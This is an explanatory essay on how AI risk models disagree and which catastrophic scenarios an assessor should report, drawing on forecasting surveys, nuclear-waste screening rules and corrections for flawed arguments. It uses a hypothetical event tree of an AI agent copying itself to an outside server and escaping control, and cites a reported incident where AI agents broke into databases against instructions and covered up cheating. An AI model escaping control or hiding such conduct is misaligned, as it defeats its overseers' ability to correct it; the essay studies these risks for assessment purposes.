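# Reporting disagreement among AI risk models and choosing which scenarios to report

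## How AI risk models disagree about what can happen

AI risk assessment means working out which harms AI could cause, how likely each is and how bad it would be. Companies assess their own AI systems before release, and governments, research institutes and forecasting groups also make assessments. They have no past cases of the worst outcomes to count, so they rely on risk models for those. A risk model is any explicit method that turns assumptions and evidence into claims about which harms can happen and how likely they are. Computer simulations and expert surveys both count.

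AI risk models give different numbers, but a more awkward problem is that they include different scenarios. A scenario is a described course of events leading to a harm, with or without a probability, and one that ends in catastrophe in one model can be absent from another. Regulation does not specify which model an assessor should believe when this happens. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and that researchers have no consensus on what counts as state of the art either.

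### What goes in and what comes out

The simplest method is trend extrapolation, which extends a curve of past measurements, such as test scores or the computing power behind new AI systems, to estimate when it will reach some level. One much-used series, from the AI testing organisation METR, tracks the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, puts the doubling time of that length at about seven months between 2019 and 2025, with signs of faster growth recently. The curve doesn't measure harm, so an assessor has to explain how agents that can finish a week-long project could cause something to go badly wrong. The assessor also has to assume that no breakthrough or plateau interrupts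 the trend.

Simulations of AI progress replace the single curve with linked equations. They take inputs such as investment, computing power and the share of research work that AI systems can do, and produce dates and speeds. Tom Davidson's 2023 simulation for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, started from AI that could perform 20% of tasks and guessed that full automation would need 10,000 times as much effective computing power. In the median run, AI went from 20% to full automation in three years. AI Futures (2025), a forecasting group, simulates the dates of milestones such as the full automation of coding and superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks). The December 2025 version of its model put automated coding three to five years later than the previous version had. METR built a deliberately simpler model, whose main output is given in the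 title of *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

Event trees come from nuclear engineering. An event tree starts from one initiating event and branches at each later step, usually into yes and no, until every branch ends in an outcome. Assigning a probability to each branch gives a probability for each outcome. A Bayesian network is more flexible. It is a diagram of events and conditions in which arrows show which ones affect which, and each item has a table of probabilities that depend on the items pointing to it. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. The models combine benchmark scores with expert estimates of the number of attackers, their attempts per year, their chance of success and the damage per success to calculate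 expected damage per year. Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. To connect benchmark scores to harm, the experts answer a question of the kind that *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out: if this is the hardest task a language model can solve, how likely is a criminal group with full access to it to succeed in writing this malware?

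Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments don't use a diagram. They collect people's judgments on a set of questions and produce a spread of dates or probabilities, often with no record of the causal story behind each answer. Written scenarios start from a set of assumptions and produce a story, frequently without a probability. In one scenario from *Advanced AI possible futures*, by the European think tank CFG, AI companies run out of good training data and progress stalls. War games put people inside such a story and record what they decide. Sarma and colleagues report that in exercises RAND ran in 2024, the players' policy advice varied dramatically with how they defined advanced AI and how much time they thought they had.

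The newest method uses language models as simulated experts. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, gave five simulated experts the same evidence but different personas, and asked each for estimates with reasons. For comparisons with human panels, they added a second round in which the simulated experts saw an anonymous summary of the first. The panels predicted withheld scores on three cybersecurity benchmarks well, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 for the two strongest language models. Their estimates differed most from those of human experts on long-range extrapolations and open-ended counts, both of which catastrophe estimates tend to need. Murray and colleagues found that simulated experts gave a lower total risk than nine human experts did on the one scenario that both groups estimated, and were more confident. Jackson and colleagues worry that the method is circular, because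 the language models making the estimates are the same kind of system as those being assessed.

### Wrong numbers and missing links

A small event tree with invented numbers shows why these methods can differ in more than their figures. An AI agent inside a company tries to copy itself to an outside server. The assessor guesses that monitoring misses 10% of attempts and that network controls fail to stop 20% of those, so 2% of attempts end with a copy outside. The tree stops there, with the outcome labelled "security breach".

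Doubt about the 10% and the 20% is parameter uncertainty, or uncertainty about the values of the quantities in a model. The assessor can explore it by trying other values, which modellers call sensitivity analysis. But even if the assessor sets both figures to 100%, so that every attempt gets out, the tree will not show a catastrophe, because catastrophe is not one of its outcomes.

Adding one causal link to the tree allows a copy on an outside server to earn money, rent computers and keep running beyond anyone's control. If this happens a quarter of the time, the tree contains a loss-of-control scenario with a probability of 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.25, or 0.5% per attempt. Halving all three numbers reduces that probability to about 0.06%, while removing the link eliminates the scenario from the tree. Doubt about whether to include the link is an example of structural uncertainty, which is uncertainty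 about which variables and causal links a model should contain.

A missing link is formally the same as a link with its probability set to zero, so differences in structure can be treated as differences in parameters. This suggests a partial remedy, which is to include a doubtful link and give it a range that includes zero, but somebody has to think of the link first. For this reason, *GATE* (2025), which presents an economic model of AI automation, separates uncertainty about inputs from simplifications in the model's structure. The model's inputs are highly uncertain, and one can vary them. But the model also takes technological progress outside AI as given, and varying the inputs can't fully correct that kind of simplification.

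The order of the steps is also a structural choice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sketches a chain of safeguards that runs from dangerous behaviour through detection and containment to intervention, but cautions that some pathways may cause harm before anyone can respond. A tree that places all harm after the response has no branch for those pathways. Leaving out one arrow can matter even more in a model with feedback. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models AI progress as a set of loops in which better AI speeds up the research that makes AI better. It shows that net acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop (an elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%). Removing one arrow sets its elasticity to zero, which makes the product zero, so the loop contributes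 nothing to the acceleration.

Parameter and structural uncertainty are both epistemic, meaning that they come from lack of knowledge and could shrink if we knew more. An example is not knowing whether monitoring misses 10% or 40% of attempts in the long run. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world itself, such as whether the engineer on duty happens to glance at the right screen tonight. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, judge the uncertainty about advanced AI to be largely epistemic, because there is little history to learn from and because developers fit these systems to data instead of designing their parts. They also explain that if an analyst merges both kinds of uncertainty into one curve of probability against damage, a reader can no longer tell chance from lack of knowledge. A family of curves keeps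 the two separate, because the distance between the curves shows how far the sources, such as experts, disagree.

Sometimes no set of curves can show the full disagreement. Much of the argument over AI catastrophe involves deep uncertainty, meaning that the parties cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes.

### Four ways for a scenario to be absent

A catastrophe can be missing from a risk model's results for four different reasons, and the results alone rarely show which one applies.

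An outcome may be missing from a model's results because the model cannot represent it. METR's simpler model does not separate research taste (a sense of which experiments are worth running) from software engineering, so it gives dates for automated research but does not cover takeoff, the possibly very fast climb from there to superintelligence. METR's note states this limitation. The absence of takeoff from the model's runs follows from its equations and is not evidence that takeoff is unlikely. The AI Futures simulation covers takeoff in a second phase. Bayesian networks have a similar limitation. Their arrows cannot form a cycle, so, as Jackson and colleagues note, a standard network cannot directly represent a feedback loop.

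A model may also include a scenario but give it a very low probability. Cunningham and colleagues include self-sustaining acceleration in their graphs, but it does not appear in their results for the present because a back-of-the-envelope calculation suggests that today's loops are too weak to produce it. They think the loops are getting stronger. If a summary leaves out every scenario below some cut-off, readers see neither the low estimate nor what it was based on.

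A model may also leave out an outcome because nobody ran the model, or the test, far enough. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on an AI system's capabilities but not upper bounds. If testers fail to get a system to break into a network, they have learned only that it did not do so with the tools and time they had. AI systems have changed a great deal since 2024, but the argument does not depend on how capable they are. Lists of scenarios can be incomplete too. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one pathway for each of six risks and acknowledges that it may omit other plausible scenarios. Jackson and colleagues conclude from their expert workshop that many current methods may in effect give a lower bound on total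 risk.

Finally, someone may have examined the scenario and ruled it out. Suppose the assessor with the event tree finds that the agent runs on a machine with no network connection. That rules out the path for that machine, for as long as it stays isolated. Real AI examples are scarce. One reason, according to Touzet and colleagues, is that the opacity of current AI systems makes it hard to obtain strong deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events. Each of the five industries they studied, from nuclear power to finance, combines such guarantees with probability estimates.

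Only this last sort of absence counts against the scenario. An observation is evidence against a hypothesis if it is less likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Let H mean "the scenario can happen" and M mean "the scenario is missing from the model". For a model that cannot represent the scenario, P(M | H) = P(M | not H) = 1, so learning M should not change anyone's estimate of H. A test that stops early is slightly more informative. Ten hours without trouble is evidence against dangers that would have appeared within ten hours, but not against slower ones.

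Whether a low rating counts as evidence is debatable. It carries whatever evidence went into the model's inputs, so it is informative if the inputs were measured, but only restates a guess if they were guessed. Leaving the scenario out of a summary adds no evidence to what the inputs already showed. If somebody has checked each step of the path and found it blocked, the low rating is a finding, and the assessor should report it as one.

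### How far apart the models are

Most published figures concern when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI is roughly an AI system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can. Sarma and colleagues collected the main figures in a review. Language models drafted most of its prose, and the human researchers checked the citations. In early 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, predicted AGI in about 2033. The median forecast in the latest large survey of AI researchers available then was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. Some forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expected AGI within one to four years.

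The fourteen-year gap between the Metaculus and survey forecasts is partly due to differences in definitions and timing. A forecasting platform needs criteria that somebody can check, and Metaculus's criteria set a lower bar than the survey's. The survey respondents also answered in 2023, before they could see the progress of the next two years. A change of definition alone made a large difference within the survey. Its median for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later than its 2047 median for a milestone that many readers would take to be the same thing.

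Other claims that seem to conflict can all be right because they are about different periods. METR puts the automation of 99% of AI research at about 2032, while Cunningham and colleagues found in September 2026 that the loops could not yet sustain an acceleration.

Differing definitions do not explain all of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 panel on which a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave 30%, a gap that is hard to attribute to the question's wording. They also report that skilled forecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about the risk of an AI catastrophe after months of structured argument in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

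### Five invented models

In this hypothetical example, five risk models address the same catastrophe, described in the same words and over the same period, so their disagreement doesn't come from differing definitions. Model A cannot represent the catastrophe. Model B gives it a probability of 0.1%, model C 1%, model D 5% and model E 20%. An assessor who has all five results must write a single report.

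The assessor has to decide whether to include the scenario in the report. Its absence from model A isn't evidence either way, since model A would lack it whether or not the catastrophe can happen. The other four models contain it, so the decision depends on how much support a scenario needs before decision-makers should hear of it.

An assessor who includes the scenario must either give a number for it or deliberately give none. Model E's figure is 200 times model B's. The assessor could use the model with the best support, combine several, or print all four figures side by side. The assessor must also decide how to report model A, which cannot produce a figure for this scenario. Entering zero would misreport that inability as a finding.

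A writer could accurately summarize this case in any of four ways: "the models disagree", "between 0.1% and 20%", "most of the models that cover it put it at 5% or less" or "one model puts it as high as 20%". A minister who reads only the third will probably be less worried than one who reads only the fourth.

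## The case for reporting only outcomes backed by evidence

The assessor could leave out any outcome that lacks good evidence, however bad it would be. Much of the argument for doing so comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) argues against using extinction probabilities in public policy. When they reissued it in 2026, they added that the estimates had become no more rigorous.

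If two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would act on the figure without asking for their evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor think people debating AI have forgotten to ask, because most probabilities we meet in daily life come from a sound method and we tend to assume the rest do too. They therefore examine how a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic.

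### What a forecast can rest on

Most risk estimates rest on past frequencies. An insurer works out a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgment. For car accidents, a different choice might shift the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. The choice is harder for a country leaving the euro, because one could count failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. For extinction through AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a forecaster mainly needs to know whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and that we can't learn this from any of these classes.

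A tested theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact big enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extend the relation between size and frequency to the big ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. AI has no comparable theory. Some forecasters assume that a general AI would need about as many computations as a human brain, and make further assumptions to estimate that number. Even if all these assumptions were correct, the forecasters would have learned nothing about whether people could control the AI.

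A forecaster without frequencies or a theory has only judgment. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, AI experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Superforecasters, who specialize in forecasting itself, gave a median of 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the written reasons and found mostly the kind of speculation that anyone might offer, with little use of quantitative models, especially on how likely a bad outcome would be once powerful AI existed.

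A good record may not be enough reason to trust a forecaster who gives no explanation, because skill at calling elections doesn't show skill at predicting AI risks, which are very different, and because exaggerating small probabilities barely changes a forecaster's score. To show the second point, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine forecaster F, who knows the true probability of every event, and forecaster G, who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F and G differ on only one event in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point.

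G's floor, ε, is 0.01 here. The logarithmic rule scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. F's average lead under this rule is of the order of ε², while luck gives the scores a variance of about 0.1. The lead becomes visible once √(0.1/N) is well below ε², where N is the number of forecasts, so N must be around 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million. This assumes that F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel and about 100,000 would be enough, which is still more than anyone will answer.

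A better risk model would not fully solve the problem, because its user would still have to allow for the chance that the model is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that no model can estimate that chance for itself, so an assessor who quantifies this structural uncertainty is relying on judgment again.

### Reasons that citizens can examine

Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to such forecasts as an academic exercise or as a help to companies making their own decisions. Governments are different because they can force people to do things. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government restricts the open release of AI systems, the companies and researchers who lose out are entitled to ask why, and they cannot check an answer like "the median expert said 3%".

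Narayanan and Kapoor also put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. These people cite high estimates, so they must answer the suspicion that the estimates are too high. One reason for the suspicion is that someone who believes AI can change the world is more likely to become an AI researcher. Another is that the logarithmic scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, but hardly penalizes one who guesses too high on rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor find the reasons for underestimation less persuasive, and they set those reasons aside because nobody is proposing to restrict freedom based on a low estimate.

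Aryeh Englander objected in a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil that uncertainty about the risk weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident about whether a policy would raise or lower it. They leave the argument for their claim to a later essay, so this one does not answer the objection.

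They want forecasters to publish the method and evidence behind each forecast, so that policymakers can judge whether the justification is good enough, and they want policymakers to ignore surveys that merely add up researchers' guesses. They don't claim that the risk is zero or that governments should do nothing about it. They largely accept that one can give probabilities to unique events, and they favour forecasts of AI milestones. Narayanan advises a forecasting panel on AI. In their 2026 follow-up, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, they grant that societies spend far too little on defences against catastrophes such as pandemics, and that people who warn of extinction through AI can be sincere.

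A rule that keeps unsupported outcomes out of a risk report goes further than they do. Their argument about freedom applies to bans and licences, and a report doesn't ban anything. It applies to reports only to the extent that they lead to bans or that officials treat a printed number as a finding.

### The cost of waiting for proof

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe also defend strict standards of evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, compares science to a court. Judges exclude rumours about a defendant even though rumours carry some information, and scientists likewise exclude much that a perfectly rational person would consider. This makes science slow, but it gives people with different starting beliefs a shared set of facts. Cotra strongly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about how dangerous AI is, but she sympathises with their essay because she expects that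 looser standards would be much more likely to lead to vaccine bans than to careful AI regulation.

Cotra worries that agreement may come too late. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, and Cotra reckons that a scientific consensus took about eighty years longer. AI changes too fast to wait that long. In a randomised trial, METR found that the AI tools of early 2025 seemed to slow experienced programmers down. When METR tried to study the tools of late 2025, the design no longer worked, because programmers left the study or changed what they worked on to avoid the risk of having to do their usual tasks without AI. Cotra thinks that strict standards of evidence have a serious chance of getting us killed in the case of AI, although she thinks researchers have a chance of reaching a consensus strong enough to support technical standards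 in time.

Arrhenius is a slightly unfair example because we remember him for being right. Strict standards also kept out wrong speculations that nobody remembers, and a fair assessment of the standards would have to count those too. But the example shows that "speculative" describes the state of the evidence at a given date, so an assessor who leaves out a scenario as speculative needs to say when somebody will look at it again.

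Members of a United Nations panel made a similar distinction in September 2026, after a former Anthropic employee had said that AI developers believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* covers an event where Joelle Barral of Google DeepMind said that investing in fear is not that helpful and that scientists should work out what they know and don't know. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, separated what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", where experts still disagree. But he also asked for a worldwide discussion of both the uncertainty and the severity of the risks, which would be difficult if reports included only what is established.

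### How nuclear regulators decide what to leave out

US rules for burying nuclear waste exclude some scenarios. A repository has to contain radioactive material for at least 10,000 years, which is too long to observe, so the Department of Energy has to model what could happen to the site. eCFR's *Technical Criteria*, as it stood in July 2026, sets out the procedure for the proposed repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada.

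The Department starts by listing the features, events and processes that might affect the repository. It groups events with a common natural cause into one class, so all credible earthquakes at the site count together. Without this step, an assessor could divide earthquakes into narrow bands of size and location until every band fell below the cut-off.

The Department then drops any event with less than one chance in 10,000 of occurring over 10,000 years, a cut-off that the Code of Federal Regulations' *Limits on performance assessments* (2010) expresses as one in 100 million per year. It may also drop a more likely event if leaving it out would not significantly change the results for the first 10,000 years.

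eCFR's text requires a technical basis for including or excluding each item. The Department must also consider alternative accounts of how the site works, where these fit the data, and assess how much they change the results. Under the rules, it should not leave out important parameters simply because they are hard to quantify.

A similar rule with the same cut-off applies at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository in New Mexico. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Scope of Performance Assessments* (2009), the Department began with over 1,200 items from repository programmes in several countries and narrowed them to about 237. It then screened out 154 of those because they were improbable, because their effects were insignificant or beneficial, or because the regulations allowed it to, and recorded a reason for each.

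Because the reasons were written down, other people could challenge them. When members of the public asked for karst (rock that water has partly dissolved) to be included in the model, the Environmental Protection Agency re-examined the evidence before deciding against it. The Department's review for 2004 changed seven of the original decisions. A later review found and corrected errors in the argument for ignoring large meteorites, but did not change the decision to leave them out.

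By 2009, the list of exclusions for low probability had 21 items, including volcanic activity, glaciation and nuclear explosions. The U.S. Department of Energy admits that it could not estimate a meaningful probability for most of them and used a qualitative argument instead. So even in geology, where the record goes back millions of years, the department mostly applied the numerical cut-off without estimating probabilities. This worked because the regulator reviewed the arguments and agreed that the events were unlikely enough.

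### A screening rule for the five models

An AI assessor could adopt a similar rule and report a scenario if at least half the models give it a probability of 2% or more. In the five-model example, D (5%) and E (20%) meet that threshold, but B (0.1%) and C (1%) don't. Model A can't represent the catastrophe. Leaving A out of the count for that reason means two of four models meet the threshold, so the assessor reports the scenario. Entering A as zero means only two of five do, so the assessor omits it.

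Nothing about the world changed between the two counts. Anyone who wanted the catastrophe out of the report could remove it by adding a model that cannot produce it. The remedy is to count only models that can represent the scenario, and to write this into the rule before anyone sees the results. Under that rule, the scenario stays in the report, but one more low estimate would remove it.

The nuclear cut-off of one in 100 million per year would give a different answer. If the five models cover ten years, the cut-off comes to one in ten million over that period. Model B's estimate, the lowest of the four, is 10,000 times higher. An assessor therefore can't cite the nuclear rules as a precedent for leaving out a catastrophe that every capable model puts at 0.1% or more.

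A deeper problem with any probability cut-off here is that applying it requires the probability in dispute. The estimates fall on both sides of a 2% cut-off, so an assessor who leaves the scenario out has to side with B and C. That choice is harder to justify if, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, nobody can tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk, because then nobody can certify that the risk is below the cut-off. Leaving the scenario out as too unlikely would also be a forecast, with no better support than the one it replaces.

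The position is stronger if the rule for reporting an outcome depends on the evidence for it instead of its probability. Counting models can't test the evidence, since it gives a measured estimate and a guess equal weight. The assessor would have to check whether each link in the chain of events has been observed or is predicted by a tested theory. In the earlier event tree, an AI agent copies itself to an outside server. The company can stage attempts and count how many get past its monitoring and network controls. It has much less evidence for the last link, in which the copy earns money and keeps running beyond anyone's control. Under an evidence rule, the report would give a 2% chance of a security breach per attempt and leave out anything that might follow the breach.

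A reader could easily take that omission as good news, since the report would not explain why the last link is missing. The forecasters at AI Futures object to the whole approach. In *AI as profoundly abnormal technology*, they dispute, among other claims, that we can set apart a category of "speculative risk" and give it low priority.

### Describing a danger without a number

An assessor who withholds a probability can still explain how the harm would come about. For example, the nuclear rules address the possibility that someone drills into the repository thousands of years from now. According to the eCFR text, neither the historical nor the geological record can supply a probability for this, so the rules leave it out of the main risk calculation. The Department must still assume that the intrusion happens, calculate how much radiation people would receive, and show that the dose stays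 within a limit.

The same method works for the escaped copy. The assessor assumes that the copy has reached an outside server and asks how long the company would take to notice, who could shut down the rented computers, and whether the copy could move before the shutdown. Answering these questions doesn't require a probability of escape, and the answers would be more useful to a government deciding what to do than a figure of 0.5%.

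Sceptics of extinction forecasts can accept a rule of reporting only outcomes backed by evidence. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, written for Breakthrough Journal by two writers who have spent much of their careers questioning environmental doom, argues for careful study of the actual pathways to catastrophe. It discusses the Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which AI agents violated their instructions, broke into outside databases and covered up cheating. The writers see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but still find reason for concern. Under the evidence rule, one step in the event tree is now observed rather than extrapolated, because the incident showed that agents can get into systems where nobody wanted them. It did not show that they could survive there against determined opposition.

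The report still needs a test for which scenarios to include, because people can describe mechanisms for any number of them, including an alien invasion. Bengio's distinction suggests one. The report could mark each link as observed or extrapolated, and include a scenario only if its early links are observed and somebody has given a checkable reason for the later ones. This test would admit the escaped copy and exclude the alien invasion, but it would also admit many scenarios that turn out to be harmless.

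The official loses a way to compare the danger with the cost of preventing it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that fit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Better monitoring of company networks would pass that test, since it also catches ordinary hackers. A halt to AI development would fail it, so an official considering one will want to know whether model B or model E is closer to the truth.

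## The case for reporting severe outcomes that only some models show

An official who is considering a halt to AI development may have to decide before anyone knows which model is right. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026), a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, expects this to happen. He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50%. He uses this rough figure to convey that several of the most basic debates about AI safety are still open, and he thinks they will stay open until it is too late to change course.

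The argument about timing doesn't depend on the 50%. According to Reed's summary of an interview with Irving, Irving thinks AI companies' plans for alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) might work, but sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working as systems go from human-level to superhuman. Someone who put the risk at 2% could agree. The best evidence would come from superhuman systems, and by then everyone would be relying on the plans. The escaped copy in the earlier event tree raises the same problem. Under an evidence rule, the report stops at the security breach because nobody has seen a copy survive on its own, and the first copy to provide that evidence may be one that nobody can shut down. Some writers call the choice between acting on limited evidence and waiting too long the evidence dilemma.

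Expecting the evidence to arrive late doesn't make the catastrophe more likely. Irving also wants a pause in AI development now, but the case for one depends on the benefits and harms of pausing. For a risk report, his argument supports the narrower conclusion that weak evidence is a poor reason to leave out a severe scenario if better evidence would arrive too late to use.

### Who decides how much risk to accept

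Suppose the official can buy a safeguard for £2 billion that would prevent a catastrophe costing £100 billion. If she only wants to minimise expected costs, she should buy it when the probability of the catastrophe is above 2%. In the five-model example, the probability is below 2% in models B (0.1%) and C (1%) and above 2% in models D (5%) and E (20%).

The assessor thinks model B has the best support and prints only its figure, so the official doesn't buy the safeguard. She might have preferred to spend the £2 billion rather than run a risk that could be 5% or 20%, but the assessor made that choice for her by leaving out the other figures. Knowing about risk models doesn't entitle assessors to decide how much risk the public should bear.

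The highest estimates matter most here, even if they are probably wrong. If the official thinks model E has a slightly better than one in ten chance of being right, E alone brings the probability above 2%, whatever the other models add. So the decision may depend on how much she trusts E, the model the assessor was most tempted to leave out.

The climate scientist Rowan Sutton made a related complaint about his own field in 2019. He argued that it should assess risk by studying unlikely but severe outcomes, such as a very large rise in sea level, as well as the most likely ones.

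The philosopher Gregor Betz has defended an approach that doesn't need probabilities, in which scientists report the outcomes that nobody has shown to be impossible. An assessor using it keeps a scenario that is missing from a model unless somebody has examined it and ruled it out. This treats missing scenarios correctly, but it is so permissive that it would also include aliens landing within ten years, because nobody has shown that to be impossible.

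### The chance that a low estimate is wrong

A low estimate can also understate the risk because the argument behind it may contain a mistake. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out that a calculated probability holds only if the calculation and everything it depends on are sound. An estimate of the overall risk must also include the case where they aren't.

Let X be the catastrophe. The argument is either sound or flawed, so the probability of X is the probability that X happens and the argument is sound, plus the probability that X happens and the argument is flawed. Writing each part as a conditional probability gives:

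P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

Ord and colleagues start with a calculated risk of one in a billion. They suppose that the argument behind it has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the original estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

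According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a disaster. It would be hard to have that much confidence in any chain of reasoning.

For model B, suppose that 0.1% is right if its argument is sound, that there is a 10% chance of a serious flaw, and that the catastrophe has a 5% probability if there is one. Then P(X) = 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0059, or 0.59%, about six times B's own figure. The result depends heavily on the two inputs that B doesn't supply:

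| Chance that B is flawed | If a flaw means 1% | If a flaw means 5% | If a flaw means 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11% | 0.15% | 0.30% |
| 10% | 0.19% | 0.59% | 2.09% |
| 50% | 0.55% | 2.55% | 10.05% |

Three of these nine results are above the official's 2% line, although B's own figure is far below it.

### Where the two inputs could come from

Records of past mistakes give a rough idea of how often arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate, based on a large database of biomedical papers, that journals would retract between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 if all papers got as much scrutiny as those in top-tier journals. The true rate of serious flaws is probably higher, because journals retract papers only for flaws that somebody noticed. Ord and colleagues also reviewed studies of arithmetic errors, which found mistakes in about 1–2% of hospital drug doses and about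 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from two leading journals. Most of the mistakes in the papers came from rounding and copying.

Small error rates add up in a long argument. A safety analysis for another collider, in New York State, took around 30 steps to conclude that the yearly chance of creating a dangerous form of matter was below two in a billion. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk it was meant to bound.

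Ord and colleagues also divide the possible flaws into those in the theory, the model and the calculation. Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, shows how a model can fail even when the theory is good. The designers expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because their model left out reactions involving one form of lithium. This was structural uncertainty, like the missing link in the earlier event tree. AI risk models rest on weaker theory and have more links that their builders could miss.

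None of these records covers AI forecasting, so how much modellers revise their own results may be a better guide. AI Futures moved its predicted date for automated coding by three to five years between two versions of its simulation. A revision that large makes a 10% chance of a serious flaw in model B look low, although it doesn't prove that either version was badly flawed.

The probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it should be for the collider. An assessor could use the other models' estimates instead. For model B, this might give 5%, which is model D's estimate. But B's corrected figure would then partly depend on D's, so averaging the two later would count D twice.

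An official can work backwards from the decision instead of choosing an exact probability of catastrophe given a flaw. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues supposed that the public would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion lives at stake and one chance in 10,000 that the safety argument was flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument for it. For model B, which has a 10% chance of a flaw, the risk exceeds the official's 2% line only if the probability of catastrophe given a flaw is above about 19%. She can ask experts whether they would put it above or below that figure.

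### When the correction matters

Ord and colleagues argue that more uncertainty is a better reason for raising an extremely low estimate than for lowering it, because practically any alternative is higher. This is convincing for an estimate of one in a billion, but less so for one of 0.1%. Someone who thinks model B's flaws exaggerate the danger could put the risk at 0.05% if the model is flawed, and the correction would then lower B's figure slightly.

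The formula usually lowers high estimates. With the same 10% and 5%, model E falls from 20% to 18.5%. The largest of the four estimates was 200 times the smallest before the correction, and is about 31 times the smallest after it. An assessor who applies the formula only to the models that find little danger therefore biases the results toward higher risk.

Finding a flaw in a safety argument doesn't always reveal more danger. The New York collider ran for five years before two researchers noticed a flaw in the argument for its safety. The argument relied partly on the Earth having survived so far, but we could only observe a planet that had survived. After correcting for this, they put the yearly risk from accelerators below one in a trillion, a more reassuring bound than the original.

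A second argument helps if it doesn't depend on the first. Physicists argued that any black holes produced by the Large Hadron Collider would decay rapidly. If that was wrong, stable black holes should still keep their electric charge, so cosmic rays would already have produced some that stuck in the Earth or other bodies. If that was wrong too, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If model B's builders found an independent argument that also had a 10% chance of being flawed, both would fail only 1% of the time, and B's corrected figure would drop from 0.59% to 0.15%. Two AI risk models that extrapolate from the same test scores wouldn't be independent in this way.

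### Writing the scenario before estimating it

The formula corrects estimates only for catastrophes that somebody has already described. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to find others. One group writes detailed scenarios, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates their probability and cost. The method is intended to counter the tendency to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

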